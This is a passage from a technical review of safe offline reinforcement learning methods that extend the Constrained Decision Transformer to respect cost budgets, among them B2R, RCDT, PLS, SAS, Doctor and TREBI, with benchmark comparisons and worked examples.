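The filter appears to account for much of the improvement in safety. Safe imitation uses the same filter and stays within the limit on 31 tasks. B2R stays within it on five others but exceeds it on one of the 31, Ant-Circle. Its larger advantage over safe imitation is in reward, especially on the driving tasks, where reward rises from 0.18 to 0.72. Compared with CDT, B2R has lower cost but also earns less reward on two of the three simulators.

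The ablations removed one part at a time on nine tasks. Without realignment, cost rose on nearly all of them and often exceeded the limit. Without the filter, cost also rose and results varied more between seeds. But removing the filter while keeping realignment is an especially harsh test. Trajectory E, with a cost of 30, would then start with a CTG of 10 like all the others, so it would appear in the training data as a good response to a budget of 10.

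A simpler remedy would be to give CDT a target below the real budget. Su and colleagues tested this on four tasks, with targets from 70 to 100 per cent of the budget. At 70 per cent, CDT matched B2R's reward of 0.71 on the circling car at a slightly lower cost (0.61 against 0.68). The stricter target didn't help on a medium-difficulty driving task, where CDT's normalized cost stayed between 1.85 and 1.97 at every setting while B2R's was 0.63. On a hard driving task, every version of CDT was safe, but none earned a reward above 0.25, while B2R earned 0.48. B2R has a clear advantage on these two driving tasks and little or none on the other two.

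Discarding trajectories leaves less training data at tight budgets. When Su and colleagues kept only 5 per cent of the safe trajectories at a budget of 10, normalized cost rose to 2.50 for the circling ball and 2.37 for the circling drone. With 20 per cent, both costs were below 1 again, but the cost on the medium-difficulty driving task reached 2.57, though that task had been safe with less data. In a separate test, B2R met tight budgets of 5 or 10 on six tasks, two of them narrowly, with normalized costs of 0.98 and 0.99.

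### A new budget needs new training data

Liu and colleagues present zero-shot adaptation to different cost limits as one of CDT's main advantages. Standard B2R lacks this ability because the budget determines which trajectories remain in the training data and what their CTGs are. Each new budget therefore requires preparing the data again and training another model. For these benchmarks that takes about two hours per task on a single graphics card, which is tolerable for a handful of budgets but inconvenient for an operator who changes the budget every day.

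The trained network still accepts other numbers, but little in its training data would make it respond to them correctly. If every training trajectory starts at 10, a starting value of 20 is outside the training range. A value of 5 appears in the data, but only after an episode has used half its budget.

Su and colleagues tested a way around this. They prepared separate datasets for budgets of 10, 20 and 40, merged them and trained one model. A trajectory that cost 3 appears three times, with starting CTGs of 10, 20 and 40, while one that cost 30 appears only under 40. Multiplying the published normalized costs by the budgets gives these realized costs:

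| Task | Model | Budget 10 | Budget 20 | Budget 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, easy roads, sparse traffic | Shared | 4.8 | 22.4 | 28.0 |
| | Separate | 2.6 | 21.6 | 32.4 |
| Ball-Circle | Shared | 9.0 | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| | Separate | 8.1 | 15.8 | 6.4 |
| Ant-Velocity | Shared | 7.3 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| | Separate | 4.5 | 9.2 | 13.6 |

The shared model does about as well as the separate ones, and its realized cost rises with the budget on all three tasks. On Ball-Circle, it also earns a higher reward at the loosest budget, 0.73 against 0.65. However, the experiment tested only budgets in the training set, so it doesn't show whether the model would handle a budget of 27. Drawing a new random budget above a trajectory's cost each time the trajectory comes up in training would cover the whole range, but the paper doesn't test this.

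The same table shows that both the shared and the separate models exceed a budget of 20 on the driving task, a violation the main results don't show. The separate models' normalized costs are 0.26, 1.08 and 0.81, which average 0.72, so the task counts among the 35 successes.

### RCDT: reweighting, values and a cost penalty

Bai and colleagues keep CDT's inputs and true labels, so one model can still take any budget. They try to make the policy safer by adding to the training loss. Write $Q_R(s,a)$ for the estimated future reward after an action and $Q_C(s,a)$ for its estimated future cost. In outline, RCDT minimizes

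$$-\sum_{\tau}\sum_t W_\tau\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)\;-\;\eta\,\mathbb E[Q_R(s,a)]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb E[Q_C(s,a)],$$

where the expectations use recorded states and actions drawn from the current policy. The first term is CDT's likelihood loss with a weight for each trajectory:

$$W_\tau=\exp\!\big(\alpha R(\tau)\big)\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\big(\gamma(c_{\lim}-C(\tau))\big),\qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

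The weight grows with return and shrinks as cost rises past the reference $c_{\lim}$. With invented settings of $\alpha=0.02$, $\gamma=0.2$ and $c_{\lim}=10$, two of the earlier trajectories get these weights:

| Trajectory | Return | Cost | Return factor | Cost factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 70 | 8 | 4.06 | 0.599 | 2.43 |
| E | 95 | 30 | 6.69 | 0.018 | 0.12 |

B counts about 20 times as much as E in training. But if $\alpha$ were above about 0.14, E would outweigh B despite its cost, because the return factor has no upper limit. B2R would discard trajectory D, which has a cost of 13, but RCDT keeps it with a weight of 1.59.

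With unlimited data, the weighting would have no effect at the first step of an episode. A trajectory's weight depends only on its total return and cost, which are the two numbers in the request at that step, so all trajectories that match the request have the same weight. The weighting matters later in the episode, when trajectories with the same remaining return and cost can have different weights because their earlier returns or costs differed. It also matters when data are limited, since the network fits heavily weighted trajectories more closely and may generalize from them to other requests.

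The second term pushes the policy toward actions with high estimated future reward, including actions that no single matching trajectory contains. Two small networks, called critics, learn $Q_R$ and $Q_C$ by temporal-difference learning. For each recorded step, the reward critic trains toward the observed reward plus its own estimate for the next state and an action drawn from the current policy. The cost critic does the same with the observed cost. Using one estimate to train another is called bootstrapping. Both critics start learning after the first 50,000 of 200,000 training iterations.

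The third term penalizes estimated future cost, and training adjusts its coefficient automatically:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\!\big(0,\ \lambda+\beta(\hat J_C-\kappa_0)\big).$$

Here $\hat J_C$ is the average cost estimate in the current batch, and $\kappa_0$ is a reference cost (the paper calls it $\kappa$). With the paper's step size of 0.0003 and a reference of 10, an estimate of 25 raises $\lambda$ by 0.0045, and an estimate of 4 lowers it by 0.0018.

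### One reference cost, many budgets

This is nearly the same multiplier update that restricts older methods to a single limit. Bai and colleagues reply that $\kappa_0$ is only a reference level for training and that the CTG still sets the budget at run time. They use a reference level of 10 in every experiment, although the requested budgets range from 10 to 80.

But neither critic takes the requested budget as an input, and $\lambda$ has the same value for every trajectory in the batch. Suppose one training example has a CTG of 80 and another has a CTG of 10. The likelihood term pulls the policy toward a different action for each, but the penalty pushes both toward lower cost with the same coefficient. The policy can therefore become too cautious at loose budgets, and it gets no extra protection against overspending at tight ones. How well it follows the requested budget depends on how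 strong the likelihood term is relative to the penalty.

The reference also differs somewhat from an episode budget, because training averages the cost estimates over steps from all parts of an episode, and late steps have little cost left. If cost accumulates evenly and the critic doesn't discount future costs, the average remaining cost is about half the episode's total, so a reference of 10 would correspond to an episode cost of about 20.

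Testing for these effects would require RCDT's realized cost at each budget, but the paper reports only the average of the normalized costs at the three standard budgets. Costs can't be negative, so if the average is at most one third, no single budget can have a normalized cost above 1. The average is that low on 5 of the 34 tasks. On another 5, the average is above 1, so the policy overspent at one or more of the budgets. On the remaining 24, the policy may or may not have overspent.

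Nine of those 24 are close calls, with averages between 0.95 and 0.99. An average of 0.99 means the policy either used at least 97 per cent of every budget or exceeded at least one. Using nearly all of three different budgets would take very precise control, so a violation at the tightest budget seems more likely.

### RCDT's results

The table compares RCDT's averages over the three budgets with CDT's from the same experiments.

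| Simulator | Tasks | CDT reward / cost | RCDT reward / cost | Within limit, CDT | Within limit, RCDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 17 | 0.55 / 1.09 | 0.59 / 0.95 | 9 | 13 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.63 / 0.68 | 7 | 7 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 0.40 / 0.95 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 7 | 9 |

RCDT earns at least as much reward as CDT on every task, with the largest gains on the driving tasks. Normalized cost falls on 17 tasks and rises on the other 17. On easy roads with sparse traffic, reward rises from 0.13 to 0.82 and cost rises from 0.25 to 0.96, so RCDT seems to get more reward from the budget there rather than make the policy safer. On medium-difficulty roads with the densest traffic, cost falls from 2.51 to 0.52 and reward still rises slightly.

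RCDT exceeds the cost limit on the harder point-goal and car-goal tasks, both car-circle tasks and Ant-Circle. Part of its advantage elsewhere may come from tuning the reward-value coefficient $\eta$, which Bai and colleagues set to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 for each task. An operator with only recorded data would need a way to choose $\eta$ without running the policy.

The ablations cover three speed-limited tasks. Each entry gives reward followed by cost.

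| Version | Swimmer | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.63 / 0.30 | 0.61 / 0.22 | 0.79 / 0.03 |
| RCDT without the cost penalty | 0.68 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.08 |
| RCDT without trajectory weights | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.04 |
| RCDT without the reward-value term | 0.66 / 0.49 | 0.77 / 0.52 | 0.78 / 0.01 |
| Full RCDT | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.45 | 0.80 / 0.01 |

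Removing either the penalty or the weights raises cost on all three tasks, while removing the reward-value term has only a small effect. But plain CDT was already well within the limit on all three, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty makes an unsafe policy safe. The harder car-goal task would have been a better test, because CDT had a cost of 1.61 there and full RCDT had 1.62.

When Bai and colleagues removed trajectories from the training data, RCDT stayed below the cost limit on all 30 reduced datasets, compared with 28 for CDT. RCDT's cost was not always lower than CDT's, however. On the ant task, when only the top and bottom 10 per cent of trajectories remained, RCDT's cost was 0.75 and CDT's was 0.40.

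Bai and colleagues discuss B2R but do not include it in their experiments. On the 34 tasks that both papers cover, B2R's published average cost exceeds the cost limit on 3 and RCDT's on 5. On the 17 shared SafetyGymnasium tasks, B2R has a lower average cost (0.71 against 0.95) and a lower average reward (about 0.50 against 0.59). The comparison is rough, because different groups ran the experiments and B2R was trained separately for each of the three budgets, whereas a single RCDT model was used for all three.

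### Relabelling with learned values

Neither B2R's filter nor RCDT's weighting combines trajectories in new ways. Wang and Zhou designed the Constrained Q-learning Decision Transformer (CQDT) to do this, which is known as stitching. They presented it at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024 and published it in 2025.

Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodriguez (2022) introduced a precursor to this idea, for tasks without costs, in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*. They argue that a Decision Transformer's inability to stitch matters most when the data contain only mediocre trajectories. Their method replaces recorded returns with targets based on learned values. Wang and Zhou extend this relabelling to data with both reward and cost.

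In the earlier depot and bridge example, suppose the careful drive to the bridge costs 2, the speeding after it costs 20, and the safe trips that start at the bridge cost 3. A learned cost estimate for the bridge can combine the two groups of recordings. If it correctly gives a future cost of 3, relabelling can change the depot label from 22 to 5, and the careful first half becomes an example of how to meet a budget of 5.

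When only reward matters, a designer can choose the label with the higher return. When cost matters too, relabelling has to balance the two, because the lowest-cost continuation from the bridge may earn little reward and the most rewarding one may incur too much cost. Wang and Zhou report that CQDT outperforms several baselines on a range of safe offline tasks.

### What learned values bring back

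Sequence models were originally attractive partly because they avoid bootstrapped value estimates. Bai and colleagues make this argument too, but they still train two bootstrapped critics. Bootstrapping gives RCDT a training signal about actions that may be better than the recorded ones, and it gives CQDT a way to join trajectories. But it also exposes both methods to errors that CDT avoids.

For cost, the absolute size of those errors matters. If RCDT's cost critic estimates 8 when the true value is 13, the update compares 8 with the reference of 10 and relaxes the penalty, although the policy is over the reference. Liu and colleagues identified this weakness in multiplier methods. The error is less damaging in RCDT, because the likelihood term keeps the policy close to the recorded actions and the critics are not used at run time. In value-based relabelling, estimation errors can instead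 make the labels too low. If the true future cost at the bridge is 8 and the estimate is 3, the depot is labelled 5, although following that route would actually cost 10. Choosing the continuation with the lowest estimate makes this mistake more likely, because it favours continuations whose costs are underestimated.

SaFormer takes a middle course by training its critic directly on the costs that followed each recorded step, so the critic's errors don't feed back into its own targets. But the critic estimates the costs the recorded drivers went on to incur, which may differ from those the new policy will incur. B2R needs no critic, but it has no explicit mechanism for combining trajectories, and in its standard form it needs a new model for each budget.

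## Correcting the request at deployment: PLS and related methods

B2R, RCDT and CQDT all change the training data or the training loss. An operator who already has a trained CDT can instead change the targets they give it. If a cost target of 20 leads to a realized cost of 30, a target of 10 may lead to a cost near 20. The cost target the network receives then differs from the budget, which is the operator's actual limit.

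Guessing the right target is hard. When Su and colleagues gave CDT targets as low as 70 per cent of the budget, its cost on one driving task hardly changed. On other tasks CDT already stays far below its budget, so the operator might do better with a higher target. Wachi and colleagues' method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), therefore measures the results of different targets and searches for the best ones.

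### How PLS searches for a better request

PLS tunes only the return target and the cost target that the user enters at the start of an episode. Write $z$ for such a pair of targets, $J_R(z)$ and $J_C(z)$ for the average return and cost when the policy runs with them, and $\kappa$ for the budget. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Train a CDT on the recorded data and freeze its weights.
2. List a finite set $\mathcal Z$ of candidate pairs, including at least one that is known to be safe.
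3. Run the policy for 20 episodes with a safe pair, and record the average return and cost.
4. Fit two Gaussian processes to all the averages so far, one for return and one for cost. For every pair, each process gives an estimate $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$, which is small near the tested pairs and large far from them.
5. Compute an upper confidence bound $\mu(z)+\alpha\sigma(z)$ on each pair's cost, and use these bounds to enlarge the set of pairs that count as safe.
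6. Among the safe pairs that could help to enlarge the set further, test the one whose cost is most uncertain. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the remaining uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance.
7. From then on, test the safe pair with the highest upper confidence bound on return, and finally keep the chosen pair for normal operation.

A Gaussian process suits this job because the paper's theorem suggests that similar requests have similar errors, so testing one request gives information about nearby ones.

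One round might look like this, with invented numbers. The budget is 20, the return target stays fixed, and the operator knows only that a cost target of 5 is safe. Twenty episodes at that target have an average cost of 9. Before the test, the Gaussian process predicted a cost of 15 at every target, with a standard deviation of 10. After it, with a margin of two standard deviations, the predictions are:

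| Cost target | Estimated cost | Upper bound | May PLS test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.1 | 11.0 | Yes |
| 10 | 9.8 | 19.3 | Yes |
| 15 | 11.4 | 27.3 | No |
| 20 | 13.1 | 32.0 | No |

PLS next tests a target of 10, because its cost is less certain than that of a target of 5. Suppose the test episodes cost 17 on average. The estimated cost for a target of 15 then rises from 11 to 22, which exceeds the budget of 20, so PLS does not try it. If the target of 10 also earned a higher return than the target of 5, the operator would end up with 10 out of these four targets, and the vehicle would use an average of 17 of its 20 units.

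The real margin is wider than two standard deviations. In round $j$, the multiplier is

$$\alpha_j=\sqrt{2\log\frac{|\mathcal Z|\,j^2\pi^2}{6\Delta}},$$

where $|\mathcal Z|$ is the number of candidates, $\Delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and $\pi$ is the ordinary constant. With 100 candidates and $\Delta=0.05$, the multiplier is 4.0 in the first round and 5.0 in the tenth. At 4.0, the upper bound for a target of 10 in the example would be about 29, so PLS would have to take a smaller step, for example to 7.

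### What the guarantees assume

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\Delta$, every pair PLS tries has an expected cost within the budget. The guarantee applies during both the search and later operation, but like the CMDP, it limits only the average cost.

A second theorem shows that, after enough tests, PLS finds a pair whose expected return is within a chosen tolerance of the best pair's, again with probability at least $1-\Delta$. Halving the tolerance takes at least four times as many tests in the reward phase. The best pair here is the best one PLS can reach from its starting point through pairs it can certify as safe, so PLS may not reach a safe pair surrounded by unsafe ones.

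CDT's results on Ant-Circle show how that could happen. Its realized cost was about 45 at a cost target of 20 but only 32 at a target of 40. With a budget of 40, the higher target is safe, but a search that only raised the cost target from a low value would encounter unsafe targets before reaching it. PLS can try to avoid them by also lowering the return target. At that budget, it found a pair of return and cost targets that performed slightly better than CDT's default request.

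Both theorems also depend on the Gaussian process being a correct model of how return and cost vary with the targets. For cost, Wachi and colleagues assume in addition that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between pairs. Their rule for enlarging the safe set $\mathcal Y$ is

$$\mathcal Y_N=\bigcup_{z\in\mathcal Y_{N-1}}\{z'\in\mathcal Z: u_N(z)+L\,d(z,z')\le\kappa\},$$

where $u_N(z)$ is the upper bound on the cost of $z$ and $d$ is the distance. A new pair counts as safe if even the steepest possible rise from a safe neighbor would keep it within the budget.

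In the experiments, however, they set $L$ to zero. Taken literally, the rule would then declare every candidate safe as soon as one was. The program presumably checks each candidate's own upper bound instead, as in the worked example. The safety guarantee would still hold with that change, because the confidence bounds hold for all candidates and all rounds at once if the Gaussian process model is correct.

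Rare accidents are a harder problem because the theory treats the error in each measured average as Gaussian. The car from earlier has a cost of 90 on one trip in ten and none on the rest, so its true average is 9. With a budget of 5, its request is unsafe, but about 12 per cent of 20-trip tests would contain no costly trip and make it look perfectly safe.

### Results at budgets of 20 and 40

Wachi and colleagues compared PLS with the CDT results discussed earlier, where the default request was the highest recorded return and a cost equal to the budget. Each entry gives normalized reward, then normalized cost.

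| Task | CDT, budget 20 | PLS, budget 20 | CDT, budget 40 | PLS, budget 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 0.72 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.72 / 1.10 | 0.70 / 0.54 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.47 / 2.23 | 0.41 / 0.77 | 0.53 / 0.79 | 0.55 / 0.82 |
| Car-Circle | 0.73 / 0.98 | 0.72 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.93 |
| Drone-Run | 0.57 / 0.34 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.60 / 0.89 | 0.62 / 0.91 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.60 / 1.12 | 0.59 / 0.90 | 0.69 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.96 |
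| Ant-Velocity | 0.97 / 0.36 | 0.98 / 0.82 | 0.97 / 0.81 | 0.99 / 0.49 |
| Walker2d-Velocity | 0.80 / 0.01 | 0.79 / 0.00 | 0.79 / 0.00 | 0.83 / 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah-Velocity | 0.96 / 0.03 | 0.99 / 0.15 | 0.97 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.01 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 0.68 / 0.12 | 0.83 / 0.42 | 0.67 / 0.56 | 0.84 / 0.20 |

PLS stayed within both budgets on all nine tasks. Each of the six comparison methods, including CDT, exceeded the budget on at least one task. On the two tasks where CDT exceeded the budget of 20, correcting the request reduced reward by only 0.06 on Ant-Circle and 0.01 on Drone-Circle.

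On Hopper at a budget of 20, where CDT had used only 12 per cent of the budget, PLS instead raised normalized cost from 0.12 to 0.42 and reward from 0.68 to 0.83. At a budget of 40, PLS earned more reward than CDT at a lower cost, so the default request for the highest return in the data did not produce the highest return.

The search also missed better requests. On Ant-Run, PLS earned 0.78 with a realized cost of about 15 under the budget of 20, but only 0.70 with the same network under the looser budget, which would also have allowed the first request. On Walker2d, the request found at a budget of 40 earned 0.83 with no measurable cost, so it would have met the budget of 20 and earned more than the request PLS found there. These gaps are small, and chance may explain part of them.

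PLS had one advantage in the comparison: it could test requests in the simulator before the final measurement, while the other methods used only recorded data. The paper does not include a simpler search with the same number of trial episodes, such as lowering CDT's cost target step by step, which would have shown how much the Gaussian process adds.

Each tested pair takes 20 episodes, so a search through 30 pairs would need 600 episodes, or 600,000 steps on the velocity tasks. That is far less than training a policy from scratch by trial and error usually takes, but a fleet operator would have to drive those trips on real roads. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few deployments may be unsafe, because the guarantee is probabilistic and an accurate Gaussian process is not always feasible. They say most deployments in their own searches were safe, with quick recovery after violations.

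PLS adapts to a new budget without retraining, but the operator has to search for targets again. The earlier measurements should remain useful, because the network's response to its targets doesn't depend on the budget. Wachi and colleagues also point out that near-optimal targets do not guarantee a near-optimal policy. If the frozen network cannot drive both quickly and safely, no pair of targets will make it do so.

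### When no low target is safe

PLS needs a safe pair to start from. Wachi and colleagues regard this as a mild requirement, because an operator can choose low targets. In their experiments, the starting pairs had cost targets between 0 and 5 and modest return targets, such as 1,200 to 1,500 for Hopper.

*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) tests whether low cost targets make CDT safe. It evaluates CDT on fifteen SafetyGymnasium tasks with cost targets from 5 up to the budget of 20 or 25, using three seeds and 100 episodes per setting. Lower targets made CDT safe on all five velocity tasks and both circle tasks. A target of 2 also made it safe on five BulletSafetyGym tasks with a budget of 10.

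On the eight goal and button tasks, CDT exceeded the budget of 25 at every target. Across the whole range of targets, its realized cost changed only from 40.9 to 37.8 on the easier car-goal task and stayed near 100 on the easier point-button task. *Certified Safety Curation* attributes this to the data, which contain no trajectories with the requested combination of return and cost.

PLS's nine tasks all come from BulletSafetyGym and the velocity group, where lowering the target tends to work. On the goal and button tasks, PLS might have no safe target to start from. The sweep varied only the cost target, so a much lower return target might still have produced a safe policy, perhaps one that hardly moves.

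### Safe-CDT: new surroundings and some new training

PLS searches in the environment where the policy will operate. *Safe-CDT*, a paper on the ICML website, addresses a CDT deployed in a new environment with different dynamics and a different budget. Return and cost targets that suited the old environment may lead to violations in the new one.

Safe-CDT uses Wilson scores to adjust the targets according to how achievable they appear. A Wilson score interval gives a plausible range for a success rate based on a limited number of trials. If 18 of 20 episodes stay within budget, the observed rate is 90 per cent, but the lower end of the 95 per cent interval is only 70 per cent. Even 20 successes out of 20 give a lower end of 84 per cent. A scheduler that uses the lower end therefore won't treat a target as reliable after only a few good episodes. If Safe-CDT counts episodes within budget this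 way, it also addresses how often a vehicle exceeds its budget, which PLS's averages don't measure.

The method also reweights by cost and fine-tunes the network with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. This takes much less compute than training a new model, but it is still training, so Safe-CDT works "without retraining" only in the loose sense that the operator doesn't start from scratch.

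In the main test, which went from the easier to the harder car-goal task, Safe-CDT had the lowest violation rate of the methods compared. Its average cost was 8.56 at a budget of 30, or only 29 per cent of the budget, so the policy may have earned less reward than the budget allowed. On other pairs of tasks, safety varied with the environment.

The paper also reports a sweep of 150 runs to support using the cost target to control CDT after such a move. This is hard to reconcile with the nearly flat response that *Certified Safety Curation* found on the easier car-goal task. The change of environment or the way each group trained its network may explain part of the difference.

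### Self-alignment: changing the prompt

A transformer's behavior also depends on the recent history in its input. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses this to make a trained Decision Transformer or CDT safer without changing its weights or running trial episodes. The method, Self-Alignment for Safety (SAS), places a short, invented history before the real episode.

To write that history, the model needs to predict states as well as actions, so Han and colleagues add a learned world model to the transformer. The system then works in two stages. It first imagines several trajectories from the current starting state and scores every step by its energy,

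$$E(s,a)=-\log\hat\rho(s,a),$$

where $\hat\rho$ estimates how often the policy visits that state and takes that action. Rare behavior has high energy. The system picks the trajectory whose rarest step is the least rare, and cuts out a few steps that end there. It then imagines more trajectories that continue from this fragment, picks the one that most consistently satisfies a stability condition borrowed from control theory (the "Lyapunov" condition), and cuts a final fragment from that. The policy begins the real episode with this fragment as its prompt.

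Neither stage uses the cost or the budget. SAS steers the policy toward behavior that is common in the data, so it promotes safety only when that behavior is safe. Han and colleagues argue that this is true of DSRL, where expert demonstrations concentrate in safe regions, but they name the reliance on data density as a limitation. If SAS were trained on data from a fleet whose drivers routinely speed, it would favor speeding.

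In its theory, the paper treats a state and action as safe if their estimated frequency is at least $d/(C_{\max}D_{\text{conc}})$, where $d$ is the budget, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step and $D_{\text{conc}}$ describes the coverage of the data. Oddly, lowering the budget lowers this threshold, so a stricter limit admits rarer behavior. The paper also bounds the probability that an imagined trajectory stays in the high-frequency region, but this doesn't limit the cost of a real trajectory.

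On twelve navigation tasks, adding SAS to CDT lowered the average normalized cost from 1.18 to 0.895 and left reward almost unchanged, at 0.392 against 0.389. The number of tasks within budget rose from three to nine. Three of those nine have an average normalized cost of 0.98 over the three standard budgets, so some of them probably exceed the tightest budget.

The results on eight BulletSafetyGym tasks are less favorable. In the conference poster, Han and colleagues report that cost fell from 1.04 to 0.37, but reward halved, from 0.68 to 0.34. Plain imitation of safe trajectories got a reward of 0.52 and also stayed within budget on average. The CDT figures here are identical to those in Su and colleagues' B2R comparison, which suggests that both papers took them from the same earlier benchmark run. If so, the comparison also reflects any differences introduced when Han and colleagues trained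 their own network with a world model.

An ablation with the ordinary Decision Transformer on the navigation tasks suggests that about half of the cost reduction from SAS comes from having any prompt, however it is chosen. The average cost was 1.24 without a prompt, 1.13 with a randomly chosen one and 1.03 with SAS.

SAS needs no retraining once the network includes a world model, but an operator with a standard CDT would have to train one first. Each episode also takes extra computation to generate the imagined trajectories. Because the filter does not use the budget, SAS cannot correct a mismatch between a particular request and its result.

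### Doctor: checking each action against the target

Other researchers have studied the same mismatch for return alone, where they call the goal return alignment. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) defines it as minimizing

$$\mathbb E\left[\left|R^{\text{target}}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right|\right]$$

with a single model for all targets. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) adds a training objective that ties the policy's behavior to the requested return.

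In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the correction while the policy runs. Their system, Doctor, is a transformer with an extra output that estimates the future return $Q(h,a)$ of an action $a$ after a history $h$. At each step, it samples $N$ return targets close to the requested one, generates an action for each, and executes the action whose estimated return is closest to the request. If the user requests a return of 50 and the candidate actions have estimates of 42, 47 and 55, Doctor executes the action with the estimate of 47.

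SaFormer's check on candidate actions treats the remaining cost budget as a ceiling, while Doctor treats its return target as a value to match.

The error of a single choice has a simple bound. Suppose that the estimates are off by at most $\epsilon$ and that the best available candidate has a true value within $\rho_N$ of the target. That candidate's estimate is then within $\rho_N+\epsilon$ of the target. The chosen action's estimate is at least as close, and its true value differs from its estimate by at most another $\epsilon$, so

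$$|\text{target}-\text{true value}|\le\rho_N+2\epsilon .$$

More candidates shrink $\rho_N$ but do not change $\epsilon$. The bound covers only one decision. Pei and colleagues expect a trend toward better agreement over whole episodes but do not guarantee it, because chance and estimation errors can build up.

On simulated walking and hopping tasks, with the highest-return trajectories removed from the data, Doctor's realized returns followed the requested returns more closely than a Decision Transformer's did. In a separate ablation, checking the candidates reduced the average gap between requested and realized return from 26.2 to 16.2 on HalfCheetah, from 12.9 to 10.4 on Hopper and from 28.6 to 12.0 on Walker2d. With three seeds and standard deviations of 3 to 8, the Hopper improvement could be due to chance. The check adds little time, since Doctor took 0.013 seconds for inference, compared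 with 0.010 for the Decision Transformer.

Once trained, Doctor can take new return targets without retraining or trial episodes. However, an operator cannot simply attach it to an existing CDT, because the value estimates come from Doctor's own joint training.

Doctor does not take a cost budget. In a simulated clinical task, changing the return target shifted a single Doctor policy's balance between treatment benefit and adverse events, but the user could not set a limit on adverse events. A version for cost would also need to estimate future cost, and its selection rule would need to treat the cost target as a ceiling. Like the older multiplier methods, it would depend on the absolute accuracy of its cost estimate.

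## TREBI: a diffusion planner that tracks the remaining budget

A diffusion planner generates a whole trajectory before the vehicle moves, so it can estimate the trajectory's cost while generating it. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses this to handle budgets that become known only at run time. Its method, Trajectory-based Real-time Budget Inference (TREBI), compares the budget with a predicted cost and steers the plan toward lower-cost behavior when the prediction exceeds the budget, so none of its networks needs to take the budget as an input.

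### From a policy to a distribution over trajectories

Online advertising is one of the paper's motivating cases. Each advertiser sets its own limits, and the platform has to start bidding immediately. The platform could train a separate policy for each of many budgets, but it would take a lot of training to avoid large gaps between them. It could also add the budget to the state, but Lin and colleagues object that this makes the training problem larger.

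They also require every trajectory to cost at most $\kappa$, while the CMDP limits only the average. TREBI's derivation looks for a distribution $q$ over whole trajectories instead of a policy. Write $p_\beta$ for the distribution of trajectories in the data. The problem becomes

$$\max_q\ \mathbb E_{\tau\sim q}[R(\tau)]\quad\text{such that}\quad P_q\big(C(\tau)\le\kappa\big)=1,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\beta)\le\epsilon .$$

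The last condition keeps $q$ close to the data. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $q$ favors trajectories that are rare in the data. The paper proves that the best distribution is

$$q^*(\tau)\propto\begin{cases}p_\beta(\tau)\,e^{\alpha R(\tau)}&\text{if }C(\tau)\le\kappa\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the five-trajectory dataset from the discussion of CDT, a budget of 10 removes D and E. The remaining trajectories, A, B and C, have returns of 50, 70 and 65. If they are equally common and $\alpha$ is 0.1, they get probabilities of 8, 57 and 35 per cent, with higher returns getting higher probabilities. The budget is an upper limit, so leaving 2 units unused doesn't lower B's probability.

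A solution exists only if the data contain enough safe trajectories. The safe distribution closest to the data is the data distribution with the unsafe trajectories removed, and its divergence from the data is $-\log P_\beta(C\le\kappa)$. If 5 per cent of recorded trajectories are within budget, $\epsilon$ must be at least 3.0. In theory, $\alpha$ depends on $\epsilon$ and the budget, but Lin and colleagues found the relationship hard to derive and set $\alpha$ to 0.1 in all their simulations.

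Replacing a policy with a trajectory distribution is exact only in a deterministic environment, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. In a stochastic environment, choosing trajectories also means choosing how chance events turn out. In the earlier example, action A earns 10 and costs 0 or 20 with equal chance, and action B earns 5 at no cost. With a budget of 5 and $\alpha=0.1$, the best distribution contains only B and the zero-cost outcome of A, so every plan stays within the budget. A policy that takes the first action of such a plan chooses A about 45 per cent of the time, so about 23 per cent of real episodes cost 20.

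### When cost guidance takes over

TREBI samples from this distribution with Diffuser, Janner and colleagues' planner. It trains three networks on the recordings: the diffusion model, a reward predictor and a cost predictor. The formula for $q^*$ jumps to zero at the budget, which gives the planner no gradient to follow, so Lin and colleagues replace the jump with a steep penalty. A trajectory's score becomes

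$$R(\tau)-n\,\max\big(0,\,C(\tau)-\kappa\big).$$

The penalty weight $n$ has to be large. Trajectory D has a return of 75 and a cost of 13. With a budget of 10, it scores 72 at $n=1$, which beats B's 70, but −225 at $n=100$.

Write $z_t$ for the budget that remains at step $t$ and $x_k$ for a plan at noise level $k$. The planner shifts each denoising step in the direction

$$g=\begin{cases}\alpha\,\nabla R(x_k)&\text{if }C(x_k)\le z_t\\[2pt]\alpha\,\big(\nabla R(x_k)-n\,\nabla C(x_k)\big)&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

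where $R$ and $C$ are now the predictors' estimates. One trip then proceeds as follows:

1. Set the remaining budget $z_0$ to $\kappa$.
2. Observe the current state and start several plans from pure noise.
3. At each denoising step, predict the plan's cost, shift the plan by the gradient above, and overwrite its first state with the current one.
4. Among the finished plans whose predicted cost is within $z_t$, pick the one with the highest predicted reward.
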